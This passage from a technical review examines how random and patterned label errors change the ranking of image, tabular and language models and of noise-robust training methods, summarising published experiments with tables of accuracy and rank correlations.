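Xue and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in ordinary image classifiers. They trained two-layer networks on MNIST, and ResNets and vision transformers on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, at many widths. On fifths of CIFAR-10 with 20% noise, test loss followed the usual double descent under a weight penalty of 0.0005 and showed a final ascent under a penalty of 0.001. On the full CIFAR-10 set, 40% symmetric noise produced no final ascent, but 30% asymmetric noise did. More data removed the final ascent, as the formula predicts. With 60% noise, it appeared when they trained on a twentieth of MNIST or CIFAR-10, but not on half of MNIST or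 a fifth of CIFAR-10.

Algorithms designed for noisy labels made the final ascent stronger. One such algorithm, early-learning regularization (ELR), helps keep a network's predictions close to those it made early in training. Without ELR, networks trained on a fifth of CIFAR-10 showed no final ascent at 60% symmetric noise. With ELR, networks trained on the full data set showed one at 40%, although less noise and more data should both have made it less likely. Xue's group reason that such algorithms restrain the network, as the penalty does, and so may help intermediate widths the most. A ranking of network sizes obtained with ordinary training may therefore not hold when the same networks are trained with a noise-robust algorithm.

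The number of trainable weights does not determine the ranking either. Xue and colleagues also varied density, the share of weights that are trainable, by freezing randomly chosen weights at zero. Denser networks had lower test loss on MNIST without noise and on CIFAR-10 with 20% noise. An intermediate density was best on MNIST with 50% noise and on CIFAR-10 with 40% noise, and also for a large network trained on car photographs with 30% or 70% web label errors. When they varied width and density together, wide networks with very few trainable weights had the lowest loss.

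Much of this evidence concerns test loss, which can rank networks differently from accuracy. The experiments also used fairly small networks trained from scratch, whereas most people building an image classifier today start from a pretrained network.

### What pretraining preserves

Fine-tuning continues the training of a network that has already learned another task, usually on a much larger data set. In experiments by Jiang's group, it reduced the effect of wrong labels on best-checkpoint accuracy. When their default network was trained from scratch on Mini-ImageNet, this accuracy fell from 73.1% with correct labels to 25.9% with 80% symmetric noise. When training started from ImageNet weights, it fell only from 85.1% to 76.1%. Pretraining did not prevent memorisation, however, and the fine-tuned network's accuracy at the last checkpoint was 19.7%.

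In 2019, Kornblith, Shlens and Le found that architectures with higher ImageNet accuracy tend to do better after fine-tuning on other tasks with correct labels. Jiang's group tested whether this also holds with noisy labels. They used seven architectures, from MobileNet-V2 with 2.2 million parameters to Inception-ResNet-V2 with 54 million, whose ImageNet accuracy ranged from 72% to 83%. They fine-tuned each at all ten noise levels and averaged the best-checkpoint accuracies. Under web noise, the correlation between ImageNet accuracy and fine-tuned accuracy was 0.91 on Mini-ImageNet and 0.88 on Stanford Cars, a collection of photographs of 196 car models. When they trained the same architectures from scratch, they found no such correlation.

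Pretrained networks may keep their ranking under label noise because they start with good features. Suppose a pretrained network already represents photographs of buses in similar ways. If 40% of the bus labels are wrong but scattered over 99 other classes, "bus" is still by far the most common label in the group, and fine-tuning only has to learn to match that label to the group. Better features produce cleaner groups, which help with both correct and noisy labels, so the same networks rank highest with either. A network trained from scratch has to form the groups using the noisy labels, so its rank depends on how its architecture and settings respond to the errors.

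The correlations are weaker evidence than they look. With only seven architectures, a measured correlation of 0.91 is compatible with a true value anywhere between about 0.5 and 0.99. Averaging over ten noise levels hides any change in the ranking from one level to another, and evaluating each network at its best checkpoint leaves out most of the memorisation of noisy labels. Mini-ImageNet is also an unusually easy case because its classes come from ImageNet, where the pretrained networks had already learned them from mostly correct labels. Stanford Cars largely avoids this problem.

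Mots'oehli, Mogale and Baek (2025), in *Balancing Accuracy, Calibration, and Efficiency in Active Learning with Vision Transformers*, fine-tuned seven transformers pretrained on ImageNet. Four were standard vision transformers (ViT), in a large (L) or base (B) version with patches 16 or 32 pixels wide. Three were Swin transformers, which compute attention within local windows, in base (B), small (S) and tiny (T) versions. The table shows their accuracy on CIFAR-10 at each rate of symmetric label noise. The last row gives Kendall's tau between each column's model ranking and the ranking with correct labels.

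| Network | 0% noise | 60% noise | 80% noise | 90% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/32 | 94.63% | 90.51% | 84.09% | 72.78% |
| ViT-L/16 | 94.21% | 89.03% | 81.25% | 66.96% |
| ViT-B/16 | 92.60% | 86.94% | 78.54% | 68.92% |
| SwinV2-B | 90.08% | 86.87% | 82.28% | 73.37% |
| SwinV2-S | 89.38% | 86.11% | 80.04% | 73.09% |
| ViT-B/32 | 88.29% | 82.25% | 76.90% | 66.71% |
| SwinV2-T | 84.86% | 80.96% | 75.22% | 65.94% |
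| Kendall's tau | 1 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.33 |

On CIFAR-10, the ranking did not change up to 60% noise. At 70%, SwinV2-B passed ViT-B/16, and at 90% it passed every other network. On CIFAR-100, the ranking held up to 70% noise, and at 90% only three of the 21 pairs of networks had changed places. Larger size did no visible harm at realistic noise rates, since ViT-L/32 led on both data sets until the noise on CIFAR-10 reached 90%.

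The Swin transformers ranked lower at most noise rates because they were already less accurate without noise. Mots'oehli and colleagues describe them as less robust, but on CIFAR-10 SwinV2-B lost 16.7 points of accuracy between 0 and 90% noise, compared with 23.7 for ViT-B/16.

The set-up probably helped to preserve the ranking. All the added noise was symmetric, early stopping limited memorisation, and the accuracies are averages over three ways of choosing images and several amounts of labelled data. The networks chose images for labelling in stages, and each run began with 1,024 correctly labelled images. These clean images matter most at 90% noise, where symmetric labels in a ten-class problem carry little or no information, so the reversals at that rate are weak evidence about training on noisy labels alone.

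A pretraining method can outperform others for reasons other than resistance to noise. In *Resolution scaling governs DINOv3 transfer performance in chest radiograph classification*, Tayebi Arasteh, Shaigan and colleagues (2025) compared three ways to pretrain networks that detect disease in chest X-rays: ordinary training on ImageNet's labels, DINOv2, and Meta's newer DINOv3. Both DINO methods learn from huge collections of photographs without human labels. With a vision transformer and images 512 pixels wide, DINOv3 beat DINOv2 on five of six collections of adult X-rays, by 0.5 to 1.8 points of AUC.

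In three of the six adult collections, a program extracted the labels from radiologists' reports, so some were probably wrong. DINOv3's lead might therefore have come from tolerating label errors rather than from better features. To check, the researchers corrupted up to 40% of the training labels. They concluded that the lead should not be attributed simply to greater resistance to noise.

The correlations that Jiang's group found do not show whether models with similar scores keep their order under noise, because the group's seven architectures differed by up to 12 points on ImageNet.

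### When the architecture suits the task

Even without pretraining, some architectures tolerate wrong labels better than others. To explain why, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2020) proposed in *How Does a Neural Network's Architecture Impact Its Robustness to Noisy Labels?* that a network resists noise when its structure suits the true function better than it suits the label errors.

Alignment is how well a network's architecture fits the function it has to learn. To measure it, one divides the network into modules and the function into matching steps, then finds how many examples each module needs to learn its step. The measure is the largest of these numbers, so a lower value means better alignment. A convolutional network is well aligned with recognising objects because its filters detect the same shape anywhere in an image. A multilayer perceptron (MLP), which connects every pixel to every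 unit, would have to learn the shape separately at each position.

For one test, the researchers built a task that favors the MLP. They added a pink pixel to each CIFAR-10 photograph and used the pixel's position as the true label. The MLP and the convolutional network can both learn this task perfectly, but the MLP needs far fewer examples. The researchers then replaced some labels with the photograph's original class, such as "cat" or "truck". These errors follow a rule that a convolutional network learns easily. Accuracy on the true labels was as follows.

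| Share of labels replaced | MLP | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 98.6% | 96.8% |
| 50% | 90.5% | 68.1% |
| 75% | 60.2% | 27.0% |
| 90% | 31.1% | 13.2% |

The MLP's lead grew from under 2 points to 33 at a replacement rate of 75%. Some of this lead arose because the MLP fit the true task better, rather than because the convolutional network fit the errors. With uniformly random errors at a nominal rate of 80%, the MLP was still 97.6% accurate, while the convolutional network performed close to chance.

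On the original CIFAR-10 task, where the convolutional networks are better aligned, Li and colleagues found a reversal that one would not expect from the hypothesis. They trained each network until it fitted nearly all of its noisy labels. The last column shows the result of DivideMix, an algorithm that treats examples with suspicious labels as unlabelled.

| Network | 20% noise | 50% noise | 80% noise | 80% noise, DivideMix |
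|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | 51.8% | 41.0% | 32.5% | 34.4% |
| Convolutional network, 9 layers | 80.9% | 55.7% | 27.5% | 91.2% |
| ResNet, 18 layers | 84.4% | 58.5% | 27.3% | 92.9% |

The MLP was more than 30 points behind the ResNet at the lowest noise rate and 5 points ahead at the highest. Linear interpolation puts the crossover at a nominal noise rate of about 73%. Replacement labels could match the true class, so only about 66% of the labels were wrong at that rate. DivideMix put the ResNet back ahead, by almost 60 points.

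This result does not contradict the hypothesis, which concerns a network's internal features rather than its predictions. To test the features, Li's group froze them and trained a simple linear classifier on them, using correct labels for 10% of the data. By this measure, the convolutional networks outperformed the MLP at most noise rates. A network that has memorised its wrong labels can therefore predict poorly but still have good features.

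Li's group proved their hypothesis only for a simplified case where the true labels and the errors depend on the same underlying features. The hypothesis is also hard to apply in advance, because nobody can write down the steps by which a photograph determines the label "dog". In practice, people judge alignment by how well an architecture learns from correct labels. Used this way, the hypothesis predicts that the clean ranking will hold, at least for features, unless the errors follow a pattern that suits the leading architecture.

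### Transformers and convolutional networks

Convolutional networks are built on the assumption that nearby pixels are related, whereas vision transformers have to learn most such regularities from data. This could make transformers without pretraining more vulnerable to poor labels. In *Investigating the Robustness of Vision Transformers against Label Noise*, Khanal, Shrestha and colleagues (2024) tested two vision transformers and an 18-layer ResNet on medical images, at symmetric noise rates from 0 to 90%.

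Trained from scratch, the architectures performed about equally on chest X-rays. On images of tissue samples, the ResNet did better, and its lead over the smaller transformer was statistically significant at noise rates from 50 to 80%. The larger transformer's accuracy on the tissue images fell between its best checkpoint and the end of training, which suggests it was memorising wrong labels.

The researchers then pretrained the transformers on the same images by hiding most of each image and training the network to reconstruct it. This stage uses no labels, so wrong labels can't affect it. Both transformers improved, especially on tissue images at high noise rates, although the larger one still lost accuracy late in training. Khanal and colleagues did not pretrain the ResNet, so the experiment shows that pretraining helped the transformers, but not which architecture would be more accurate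 if both were pretrained.

Their results for models trained from scratch differ from those of Han and colleagues, who found that, without pretraining, a transformer outperformed a convolutional network. Han's group used a compact transformer designed for small data sets, a different kind of noise and different images. Neither architecture always ranks higher, and these experiments differ in too many ways to show which setting determines the order.

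### Choosing an architecture with random labels

When labels carry no information, no network can learn the task from them, so the ranking of networks by accuracy should be random. Architecture search, in which a program compares thousands of candidate architectures and picks the most promising, provides a large-scale check. *Neural Architecture Search with Random Labels* (Zhang, Hou and colleagues, 2021) used a collection of 15,625 architectures whose accuracy after training on correct labels was already known.

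Training each candidate architecture separately would take too long, so one study trained a single large network that contains all the candidates as parts with shared weights, once with correct labels and once with labels assigned at random. It then ranked the candidates in two ways, by validation accuracy and by the angle between each candidate's starting weights and its trained weights. A large angle means that training changed the weights a lot, which the study takes as a sign that the architecture learns quickly. The table gives Kendall's tau between each ranking and the true order.

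| Training labels | Ranked by | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet16-120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Validation accuracy | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| Correct | Weight angle | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| Random | Validation accuracy | 0.09 | −0.02 | −0.03 |
| Random | Weight angle | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.47 |

With random labels, ranking architectures by accuracy was little better than chance. Ranking them by weight angle still ordered about three quarters of pairs correctly, more than accuracy did with correct labels. On CIFAR-10, the architecture chosen by angle after training on random labels reached 93.5% accuracy once trained on correct ones, compared with 80.6% for the one chosen by validation accuracy.

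Zhang and colleagues also checked whether the angle favours certain architectures regardless of training. When they calculated it between two sets of random starting weights, the search chose worse architectures than a random search did. Fitting random labels evidently provides some information about an architecture, perhaps how easily it can fit images of that kind. But even the accuracy ranking with correct labels was rough, because sharing weights is a poor substitute for training each candidate fully.

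Labels made from the images themselves are a better guide to architecture rankings than random labels. In *Are Labels Necessary for Neural Architecture Search?*, Liu, Dollár and colleagues (2020) trained 500 architectures from each of two collections on tasks that need no human labels, such as recognising how far an image has been rotated or putting its shuffled pieces in order. They also trained the same architectures to classify images with correct labels. The Spearman rank correlation between accuracy on these tasks and classification accuracy was typically above 0.8. Spearman's coefficient is usually higher than Kendall's tau for the same data, so this figure is not directly comparable with those in the table.

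Someone whose labels are mostly wrong could therefore choose an architecture using only the images. The network would still have to learn the task from those wrong labels, though, and both groups tested their chosen architectures only after training them on correct labels.

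## Random errors and patterned errors

Experimenters usually add label errors at random, because random errors are easy to produce and control, but errors in real data tend to follow a pattern. A health survey may miss hypertension mostly among poor people, who see doctors less often, and an image search may return the same wrong object many times. Patterned errors can reverse model rankings that random errors at the same rate leave unchanged.

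### Why random errors cancel

Suppose a training set holds 100 patients, sorted by blood pressure into ten bands of ten. Patients in band 1, whose pressure is dangerously low, and in bands 6 to 10 need treatment. A band learner predicts the majority label within each band, roughly as a decision tree would. A cut-off learner picks a single pressure and predicts that everyone above it needs treatment. With correct labels, the band learner makes no mistakes and the cut-off learner misclassifies only band 1.

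The table shows what happens when twelve of the 100 labels are wrong, depending on where the errors fall.

| Wrong labels | Band learner, test error | Cut-off learner, test error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 10% |
| Twelve, spread over all bands | 0% | 10% |
| Six in band 6, six in band 7 | 20% | 30% |
| Six in band 9, six in band 10 | 20% | 10% |

When the errors are spread out, each band has one or two wrong labels and eight or nine correct ones, so every majority is still right. If each label is independently wrong with probability 12%, a given band has a wrong majority only about once in 2,500 times.

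Six wrong labels in one band are enough to change its majority. Errors in bands 6 and 7 also move the cut-off learner's boundary to just above band 7, where it disagrees with 18 training labels instead of 22. Errors in bands 9 and 10 leave the boundary where it was, because no single cut-off can fit them without misclassifying bands 6 to 8. The ranking reverses only when the errors are in bands 9 and 10.

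A majority-vote learner gets a region wrong if just over half of the training labels there are wrong. Errors at rate ε can therefore make its predictions wrong for almost 2ε of new examples if the errors cluster, but for hardly any if they are random and each region holds enough training examples.

### How many classes the errors fall on

With more than two classes, the damage also depends on how many wrong classes share the errors. Oyen, Kucer and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution*, study noise that moves labels from each class evenly to s other classes. The correct label keeps a share 1 − ε and each of the s wrong labels gets ε/s, so the correct one is the most common as long as

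ε < s/(s + 1).

Symmetric noise with ten classes spreads the errors in each class over the nine others, so s = 9 and the limit is 90%. If all the errors in a class go to one other class, s = 1 and the limit is 50%.

Their CIFAR-10 experiments, which compared ordinary training with Mixup and three other methods for noisy labels, show how this affects a ranking. CleanLab uses a model's predictions to find and remove examples with doubtful labels. Co-Teaching trains two networks, each on the examples that have a small loss under the other. Symmetric cross-entropy (SCE) adds a noise-tolerant term to the usual loss. These are the accuracies on correct test labels after training with 60% of the labels wrong.

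| Method | Errors go to one class | Errors go to two classes | Errors go to five classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 35.3% | 40.6% | 48.7% |
| Co-Teaching | 22.8% | 43.3% | 50.2% |
| CleanLab | 21.7% | 73.1% | 81.7% |
| SCE | 15.5% | 42.9% | 63.5% |
| Mixup | 12.3% | 64.3% | 76.0% |

Kendall's tau between the first and last columns is −0.6. When 60% of the labels are wrong and all the errors go to one class, the most common label for each kind of image is wrong, so a method good at recovering the most common label learns the wrong class. Ordinary training probably comes first because it memorises individual labels, and 40% of those are correct.

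The same methods can also rank differently on different data sets. At 20% noise with one alternative class, CleanLab was 10 points better than ordinary training on CIFAR-10 but 6 points worse on CIFAR-100. Oyen and colleagues suggest that accuracy on CIFAR-100 is too low for the model's predictions to separate correct labels from wrong ones.

In theoretical analysis, the most damaging label errors depend on the individual example. They replace the true class with the runner-up where the true class is clearly the most probable. Classes overlap near a real boundary, so a learner that picks the less likely class there loses little accuracy. It loses much more if it learns a false boundary in the middle of a class. On artificial data with ten classes, a small network tolerated uniform errors well at rates of 10% and 20%, but these example-dependent errors clearly lowered its accuracy at the same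 rates.

The difference was small on photographs. With 20% noise and one alternative class, ordinary training reached 76.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when the errors depended on the image and 78.2% when they depended only on the class. The experimenters chose which photographs to mislabel by comparing the shapes in them, and that pattern may not have been easy for the network to learn.

### Errors in one subgroup

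In tabular data about people, errors often concentrate in one group. The benchmark by Jackson and colleagues covers both these errors and random ones. In each data set, they applied a 30% noise rate to the labels of one subgroup, such as people in poverty, with most of the errors in the same direction. The subgroups were small, so only about 7% of all labels changed.

So few errors can matter because they are concentrated in one group. Suppose a poor person with certain features has hypertension with probability p, and 30% of the positive labels in this group become negative. The recorded probability is then 0.7p, which exceeds one half only if p > 0.71. A model that fits the records perfectly will predict "healthy" for poor people whose true risk is between 50% and 71%. It will also score a poor person with a true risk of 80% (recorded as 56%) below a richer person with a true risk of 60%,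 which lowers its AUC. Random errors at a rate of 7% pull all the probabilities towards one half without changing their order.

The measured losses fit this account. Biased noise reduced ResNet's AUC by 4.4% on average, about as much as random noise at rates of 30% to 40%. On the hypertension data, CatBoost lost accuracy much faster with biased errors than with the same number of random ones.

Under heavy random noise, the FT Transformer overtook CatBoost in AUC, but the transformer's averages omit two data sets that had too many columns for it. The omission may have helped the transformer, because CatBoost's averages include both data sets and its AUC tended to fall further the more columns a table had relative to its rows (a correlation of 0.52 across all 15 data sets).

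Jackson's group also tested random noise at 50% and found a significant loss of accuracy there, but no significant loss up to 40%. This is weak evidence that the models are unaffected up to 40%, because accuracy differs so much between data sets that an average drop of about 6 points was not significant in their test.

For biased noise, they compared the FT Transformer with XGBoost, which they considered the most robust boosting model. The transformer had the higher peak AUC on 10 of 13 data sets, and its average loss of AUC was a third smaller. But its results depended heavily on the settings. Its accuracy had a standard deviation of 6.2% across trials, compared with 2.03% for XGBoost, and its average over all settings fell further than XGBoost's.

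Comparing models by their best trial favours the one whose results vary more. If 20 trials give normally distributed results, the best is about 1.9 standard deviations above their mean. Someone with noisy data also has to find the best settings, usually using validation labels with the same biased errors, which can lead them to rank models wrongly. For biased noise, the transformer looks like the better choice if there is a large tuning budget and some correct labels are available; otherwise, XGBoost is safer.

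Jackson and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that attention may reduce the weight of corrupted features, while a tree splits early on whichever feature best separates the recorded labels. A tree can isolate the subgroup with one split on poverty and then fit the subgroup's wrong labels separately, so the suggestion about trees is at least plausible.

This kind of damage may not show up in accuracy at all. On census data about unemployment, where only about 3.5% of the labels are positive, accuracy stayed near 97% after biased noise. Yet logistic regression, which scores each person by a weighted sum of features, treated racial groups far less equally. The gap between groups in the share of positive cases it found rose from about 0.16 to 0.79. Always predicting the common class would have been about 96.5% accurate, so ranking these models by accuracy reveals little about them.

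### Eight training methods on the same features

A common way to build a medical image classifier is to pass every image through a large pretrained network once, keep the resulting features frozen, and train only a small classifier on them. Li and Wang (2026), in *Beyond Small-Loss*, compared eight ways to train that classifier with noisy labels. Since all eight start from identical features, differences in their ranking come from the training method alone. Three of the eight were Co-Teaching, DivideMix (which also sorts examples by their loss) and early-learning regularization (ELR, which preserves early predictions). The other five were these:

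- Ordinary training minimises cross-entropy, with extra weight on rare classes.
- A linear probe uses a single linear layer in place of a small network.
- Label smoothing softens each target, for example to 90% for the recorded class with the rest spread over the others.
- CUFIT first trains a linear classifier on everything. A small network then learns only from examples whose labels match the linear classifier's predictions, and filters them again for a final network.
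- SOP (self-paced oversampling) shows some examples more often than others as training proceeds.

The main test used DINOv2 features and ISIC2019, a collection of 25,331 photographs of skin lesions in eight diagnostic classes. The asymmetric noise changed labels to similar diagnoses, such as melanoma to ordinary mole. The measure is balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of images correctly classified in each class, so a rare disease counts as much as a common one. These figures average five runs per condition and come from the first version of the study, which Li and Wang later enlarged.

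| Method | Correct labels | 40% symmetric noise | 40% asymmetric noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label smoothing | 69.3% | 46.3% | 55.1% |
| Ordinary training | 68.4% | 45.4% | 53.6% |
| SOP | 67.7% | 46.1% | 53.0% |
| CUFIT | 66.0% | 51.9% | 56.7% |
| ELR | 63.4% | 55.6% | 53.3% |
| Co-Teaching | 63.2% | 50.5% | 35.1% |
| Linear probe | 62.2% | 40.9% | 48.1% |
| DivideMix | 62.1% | 49.7% | 52.1% |
| Kendall's tau with first column | 1 | −0.07 | 0.50 |

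A different method leads in each column. The ranking under symmetric noise had almost no relation to the clean ranking, while asymmetric noise kept about three quarters of the pairs of methods in the same order. Symmetric noise also harmed most of the methods more, contrary to what the blood-pressure example would suggest.

The unequal class sizes probably explain this. ISIC2019 has 12,875 photographs of moles and only 239 of dermatofibroma, a harmless skin growth. If 40% of the labels in each class change and spread evenly over the other seven classes, about 740 moles are labelled "dermatofibroma", while only about 140 real dermatofibromas keep that label. Giving rare classes extra weight amplifies those errors. Asymmetric noise moves mole labels to fewer classes and can leave many rare ones almost unaffected. Random errors therefore cancel reliably only when no class is so large that its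 mislabelled examples outnumber the correct ones in a small class.

### What noise-robust training costs on clean data

With correct labels, CUFIT was 2.4 points worse than ordinary training, ELR 5.0, Co-Teaching 5.2 and DivideMix 6.3. Methods that select examples discard useful ones along with mislabelled ones. At 40% symmetric noise, CUFIT's first filter kept 39% of the training set. Of the labels it kept, 82% were correct, but it discarded nearly half of the correctly labelled examples.

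The noise rate at which the four methods overtake ordinary training depends on the pattern of the errors. With symmetric noise, all four were ahead at 10%, and linear interpolation between the measured rates puts the crossing points between 4% and 9%. With asymmetric noise, CUFIT drew level at about 9% and led by only half a point at 20%. ELR was ahead at 30% but not at 40%, and DivideMix and Co-Teaching were never ahead. If about 5% of labels are wrong, as estimates for real data sets suggest, someone with these features would gain little from any of the four methods and could lose several points.

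Label smoothing does not hurt performance on clean data here. It uses every example and only makes the classifier less confident. It was the best method at 10% and 20% asymmetric noise, tied with CUFIT at 30%, and fell behind CUFIT at 40%. Under heavy symmetric noise, it was barely better than ordinary training because it does not identify wrong labels.

CUFIT's design came from an earlier reversal of this kind. *Curriculum Fine-tuning of Vision Foundation Model for Medical Image Classification* (Yu, Ko and colleagues, 2024) compared a linear probe with adapters, small trainable modules inserted into a pretrained network. The adapters were more accurate when the labels were correct, but the linear probe was more robust to wrong ones, so CUFIT uses the probe to select examples for the adapters. In Li and Wang's benchmark, however, the linear probe came last under symmetric noise at every rate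 from 10% to 40%.

### Why ELR and CUFIT change places

ELR beat CUFIT by 3.7 points under 40% symmetric noise and lost to it by 3.4 points under 40% asymmetric noise. Both differences were statistically significant over the five runs (p = 0.005 and p = 0.001).

ELR relies on the classifier's early predictions, which mostly reflect correct labels when the errors are random. If many images of one disease are labelled as a similar disease, the early predictions may already confuse the two, and ELR then preserves that confusion. The results for individual classes fit this explanation. Asymmetric noise changed some labels of basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer, to benign keratosis. Under this noise, ELR recognised 33% of basal cell carcinomas, while CUFIT recognised 53%.

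CUFIT checks whether each label matches the prediction of a simple classifier. This check was nearly as reliable under asymmetric noise as under symmetric noise, with 79% and 82% of the kept labels correct. When Li and Wang selected the same number of examples by smallest loss, the share of correct labels fell from 95% under symmetric noise to 82% under asymmetric noise. They conclude that selection by loss fails with frozen features, but in this comparison it was more accurate than CUFIT's check under both kinds of noise. They have stronger evidence from a larger selection of about 60% of the examples under asymmetric noise, where only 68% of the selected labels were correct, hardly better than the 60% expected from random selection.

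The ranking of the two methods also depended on the data and the features. On BloodMNIST, a set of 17,092 blood-cell images with much more evenly sized classes, ELR beat CUFIT under both kinds of noise. On the skin photographs with 40% asymmetric noise, ordinary training, CUFIT and ELR were within 1.3 points of each other when the features came from BiomedCLIP, a network pretrained on medical images and text.

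### When wrong labels look easy

Co-Teaching changed rank the most, from third under 40% symmetric noise to last under 40% asymmetric noise, where it was 18.5 points behind ordinary training. It no longer recognised any cases of three of the eight diagnoses, including squamous cell carcinoma, which is malignant. Its overall accuracy was still 68% because it did well on the common classes.

Co-Teaching assumes that wrong labels have large losses. But examples of rare diseases also have large losses because the classifier sees few of them, and asymmetric errors raise those losses further. Selecting examples by loss across the whole data set at once then removes the rare classes almost entirely. The collapse occurred with all three pretrained networks that Li and Wang tried. On BloodMNIST, under the same rate of asymmetric noise, Co-Teaching reached 94.1%, compared with 82.3% for ordinary training.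 This result supports the explanation, although blood cells and skin lesions differ in more than their class sizes.

Balanced true classes do not fully protect Co-Teaching either. Islam and colleagues compared two sets of labels for CIFAR-10, whose true classes are equally common. One set came from classifiers labelling degraded photographs, and the other from less reliable classifiers labelling clear ones. The learners trained on clear photographs in both cases.

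| Source of the errors | Wrong labels | Ordinary training | Co-Teaching | DivideMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unreliable classifiers | 10.8% | 84.4% | 85.6% | 69.2% |
| Slightly frosted photographs | 10.1% | 85.0% | 86.8% | 71.9% |
| Unreliable classifiers | 47.8% | 63.3% | 65.8% | 57.8% |
| Photographs with visual noise | 49.2% | 60.6% | 44.9% | 45.8% |

At about 10% noise, the ranking was the same for both sources of errors. At nearly 50%, Co-Teaching was 2.5 points ahead of ordinary training with one source, but almost 16 points behind when the errors came from classifiers. The classifiers had labelled so many of the noisy photographs "frog" that the label's share rose by 22 percentage points, and only 24% of the photographs labelled "frog" showed frogs. When one wrong label is this common, a network learns to predict it early, so the mislabelled photographs have small losses. Co-Teaching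 keeps the photographs with small losses, so it keeps these and discards correctly labelled ones.

These figures average only three runs, and a different pool of classifiers might have favoured a different class. Still, ordinary training lost just 2.7 points between the two high-noise sets, so most of the reversal happened because selection by loss failed, rather than because the training data was harder.

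### Errors from the web

Mislabelled images from web searches are patterned too, but they often do less harm than random label changes. Jiang and colleagues replaced part of a training set with mislabelled search results. For comparison, they made matching synthetic sets by keeping the original images and changing the labels at random. The table shows best-checkpoint accuracy on correct test labels for pretrained networks, averaged over ten noise rates from 0 to 80%. Dropout switches off random units during training. MentorNet gives less weight to examples with large losses, and MentorMix, the group's own method, combines MentorNet with Mixup.

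| Method | Mini-ImageNet, random errors | Mini-ImageNet, web errors | Stanford Cars, random errors | Stanford Cars, web errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 82.3% | 81.6% | 70.0% | 82.4% |
| Dropout | 82.8% | 81.8% | 71.7% | 83.8% |
| Mixup | 81.7% | 82.4% | 73.1% | 85.0% |
| MentorNet | 82.9% | 82.4% | 75.9% | 82.6% |
| MentorMix | 84.2% | 83.3% | 78.2% | 86.9% |

On the car photographs, MentorNet beat Mixup by almost 3 points with random errors but trailed it by more than 2 with web errors, where it barely improved on ordinary training. On Mini-ImageNet, Mixup was slightly behind ordinary training with random errors and slightly ahead with web errors. MentorMix did best in all four of these comparisons, but when the networks were trained from scratch on cars with web errors, dropout beat it by 84.1% to 83.6%. The ranking of training methods was thus less stable than the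 ranking of pretrained architectures, which kept roughly their ImageNet order under web errors.

Most of these gaps are small, and the published uncertainty ranges don't show which are real. The ranges measure the spread across ten noise rates, from 0% to 80%, so they would be wide even if repeated runs agreed closely.

Jiang's group suggest that web errors do less harm because the wrong images resemble the right ones. Another reason may be that many of the wrong images show things outside the list of classes. If a picture of a dashboard is labeled as a particular car model, the network learns something useless, but no test photograph looks like that picture. A random label change, by contrast, puts a wrong label on the kind of photograph that appears in the test. Patterned errors move the network's decision boundary only if they outnumber correct labels in a region where test examples lie.

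The same resemblance makes web errors hard to detect. With half of the labels wrong on Mini-ImageNet, MentorMix improved on ordinary training by 16.3 points when the errors were random but by only 2.4 when they came from the web. A method can therefore rank high on synthetic noise because of an ability that helps little on web data.

### A pretrained model for tables

TabPFN is a transformer for tabular data that was trained once on millions of artificial tables. To make predictions for a new table, it takes both the labelled and unlabelled rows as input and predicts the missing labels in a single pass, without changing its weights. Wrong labels can still mislead it, but it does not gradually memorise them as an ordinary network does over many passes through the data.

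Hu and Ghelichi (2026), in *Noise Immunity in In-Context Tabular Learning*, randomly flipped up to 35% of the labels in an artificial table with 6,000 rows and 16 features, two of which were informative. TabPFN's AUC did not fall, and most of its attention stayed on those two features. However, the task was easy, because TabPFN had thousands of rows from which to learn the effect of two features, and Hu and Ghelichi tested no other model. The result therefore shows that TabPFN tolerates random errors, but not that it would rise in a ranking.

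*TabPFN* (2025), a statistical study of the TabPFN model, compared it with nearest neighbours and linear discriminant analysis (LDA), which random label errors usually make inconsistent. With 30% of the labels wrong and at least 5,000 training examples, TabPFN came close to the lowest achievable error. LDA was not robust, and nearest neighbours was less robust than TabPFN in most settings. Classical methods usually trade accuracy on clean data against robustness to noise, but TabPFN seems to avoid that trade-off at these sample sizes.

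*TabPFN beyond Tabular Data* (2026) compared TabPFN with classical classifiers trained on the same features, which pretrained networks had extracted from images, text and sound. TabPFN won a larger share of the comparisons as the researchers added symmetric noise to the training labels. When they kept all the feature dimensions, TabPFN won more than half of the comparisons at 10% noise only with the larger training samples (k ≥ 400, where k sets the sample size). At 20% noise, it won more than half from k = 50 upwards, with win rates between 0.53 and 0.80.

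In *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), TabPFN also kept its lead over XGBoost under several deliberate attacks. But the other three studies used random label errors, which leave the correct label in the majority. If 30% of the positive labels in one subgroup were wrong, the table would support the wrong conclusion about that subgroup, and a model that infers the most plausible rule from the table could infer a biased one.

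## Language models trained on wrong answers, preferences and rewards

Developers usually train a language model in stages, each with its own kind of target. After the model learns to predict ordinary text, they may fine-tune it on given answers, on people's preferences between answers, or on rewards for answers it generates. Wrong answers, reversed preferences and mistaken rewards affect the model differently, so a ranking of models that stays the same under one kind of error may change under another.

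### Wrong answers in fine-tuning

*Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) compared GPT-2 (124 million parameters), Qwen2 (500 million) and Llama-2 (7 billion). The researchers fine-tuned each model on three tasks: judging whether a Yelp review is positive or negative, finding the answer to a question in a passage, and translating English into French. They corrupted the targets by reversing the sentiment label, or by replacing the answer or translation with one from elsewhere in the data. These are the accuracies on the sentiment task.

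| Model | Correct labels | 20% reversed | 30% reversed | 40% reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 | 94.4% | 90.7% | 81.6% | 57.7% |
| Llama-2 | 94.1% | 91.6% | 95.1% | 85.1% |
| GPT-2 | 91.3% | 90.7% | 88.8% | 75.5% |

Qwen2 went from first place to last. It started 3 points ahead of GPT-2, tied with it at 20% noise and finished 18 points behind. Kendall's tau between the first and last columns is −0.33.

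The order of the models never changed on the other two tasks. In translation, the models started 7 and 40 points apart on BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation, and none lost more than about 3 points at 40% noise. The type of error probably also helped preserve the order, because wrong translations are nearly all different from each other, while reversed sentiment labels all fall on one class.

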